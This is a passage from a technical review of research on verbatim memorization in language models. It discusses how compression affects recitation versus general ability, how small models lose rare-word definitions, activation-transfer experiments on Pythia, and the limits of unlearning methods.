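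General ability seems to suffer more than recall when both are measured per passage. The rise in perplexity amounts to 0.79 bits per token, or 25 bits over 32 tokens, which makes an ordinary passage about 40 million times less probable. The number of recited passages fell by less than a factor of 4. Dividing the logarithm of recall by 32, to express it per token, would bring every selectivity in the paper below 1. That isn't a proper correction either, because a rate of exact matches is not a probability. A fair test would measure the code lengths of memorized and unseen passages before and after rounding. Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence that memorized text is stored in a more fragile form.

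The effect of model size is also uncertain. At 4 bits, the model with 160 million parameters kept 39 per cent of its recall, the one with 410 million kept 27 per cent, and the one with 1 billion kept 72 per cent. The paper says that the share kept grows with size, but the 410-million model kept less than the smallest one.

### Words a model can write but not define

Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 compressed models on 429 rare English words. They asked each model to write three sentences with each word and, separately, to define it. At about 2.6 bits per parameter (3 bits for one model), the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20 to 67 per cent of their correct definitions. Most lost much less of their ability to include the word in a sentence. For example, Granite-4.0-H-1B included the word nearly as often as before, but the share of words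 it defined correctly fell from 84 to 48 per cent. It no longer recognized "dirge", a mournful song, as an English word, but still wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe".

That sentence also shows how easy the first task was. The word was in the prompt, and the researchers checked only whether it appeared, not whether the model used it correctly. The gap between the tasks therefore mostly reflects the difference between copying from the prompt and remembering.

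Comparing definitions of rare and common words is a better test because the task is the same for both. All eight of the small models lost more of the rare definitions, and the difference was statistically significant in six. With 3-bit compression, the smallest model lost 47 per cent of the rare definitions but only about 3 per cent of the common ones. These results agree with Merullo and colleagues' findings on rare facts, and with the loss of stored facts at 4 bits in the biography experiments.

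Most models with 3 billion parameters or more kept nearly all their definitions, although three compressed versions stopped working altogether. Singh and colleagues also cite a study of models with 8 to 9 billion parameters in which accuracy fell more on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones, so rare knowledge may not always be lost first.

Their results are another reason to be cautious about using perplexity to measure general ability. Compression raised the perplexity of two models by nearly the same amount, 47.6 and 44.7 per cent, but the first model lost 43.6 per cent of its definitions and the second lost only 3.6 per cent.

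A model could lose rare knowledge first even if it doesn't store that knowledge separately. If it scores the right meaning of a rare word only slightly above the others, a little noise anywhere in the network could change its answer.

### Recitation that uses general ability

Huang, Yang and Potts argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) that models have no dedicated store for the text they can recite. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued training two copies of each on nearly identical data. Only one copy saw a set of new passages, repeated at fixed intervals.

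Models that were better at predicting text memorized longer stretches, even when the number of parameters and repetitions was held fixed. Passages were usually harder to memorize when their tokens were shuffled. Both results suggest that a model uses its knowledge of the language when it memorizes. A copy of the model that had never seen the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the 2,000 recited tokens analyzed.

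The researchers then moved internal activity from the copy that had memorized a passage into the one that hadn't. Moving activity at a single layer could make the second copy produce the next token or two, but almost never four in a row, so no single place held the whole passage. In most layers, over half of the transfers that produced the right token still worked when the second copy used its own attention or MLP component at that layer, which it had learned without seeing the passage. In a few early layers, only about 30 per cent did, and the researchers think those layers probably store some of the memorized information.

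They also tested methods designed to make a model forget chosen passages. After two of these methods, the model still completed 22 per cent of the passages from the original prompts. It completed 56 per cent when the researchers shifted the prompts or replaced single words with similar ones, so the methods had mostly blocked particular prompts without removing the text.

These experiments used small models from only a few families, and the transfers between copies used a model with just 160 million parameters. Other methods might also work where these failed.

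### How far the two can be separated

A rough calculation shows how recitation can depend on general ability but not the reverse. Encoding an unseen 50-token passage takes about 850 bits without any knowledge of English and about 150 with it. To recite the passage, a model that knows English must also store most of those 150 bits as information about that particular text. Removing this information stops the recitation but leaves the knowledge of English, whose removal would damage both recitation and general ability.

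Huang and colleagues show that a model recites memorized text with much of the same machinery it uses for ordinary text, which explains why nobody can find a whole passage in one component. Merullo and colleagues show that editing a model can still stop most recitation while leaving logical reasoning intact.

The separation is still far from complete. In one layer of the unedited OLMo model, the lower-ranked half of the components responded only about 23 per cent more strongly to memorized text than to other text, so they also responded to ordinary text. After the edit, shifted prompts raised the average length of correct recitation from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memories completely.

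Their edit seems to separate what a model uses often from what it uses rarely. The rarely used part includes recited passages, but also obscure facts and the mechanisms for exact calculation, which most people would count as general ability. The matched models of Huang and colleagues would allow a stricter test. Researchers could apply the edit to the copy that memorized the new passages and check whether it then behaves like the copy that was never trained on them. Neither group reports having tried this.
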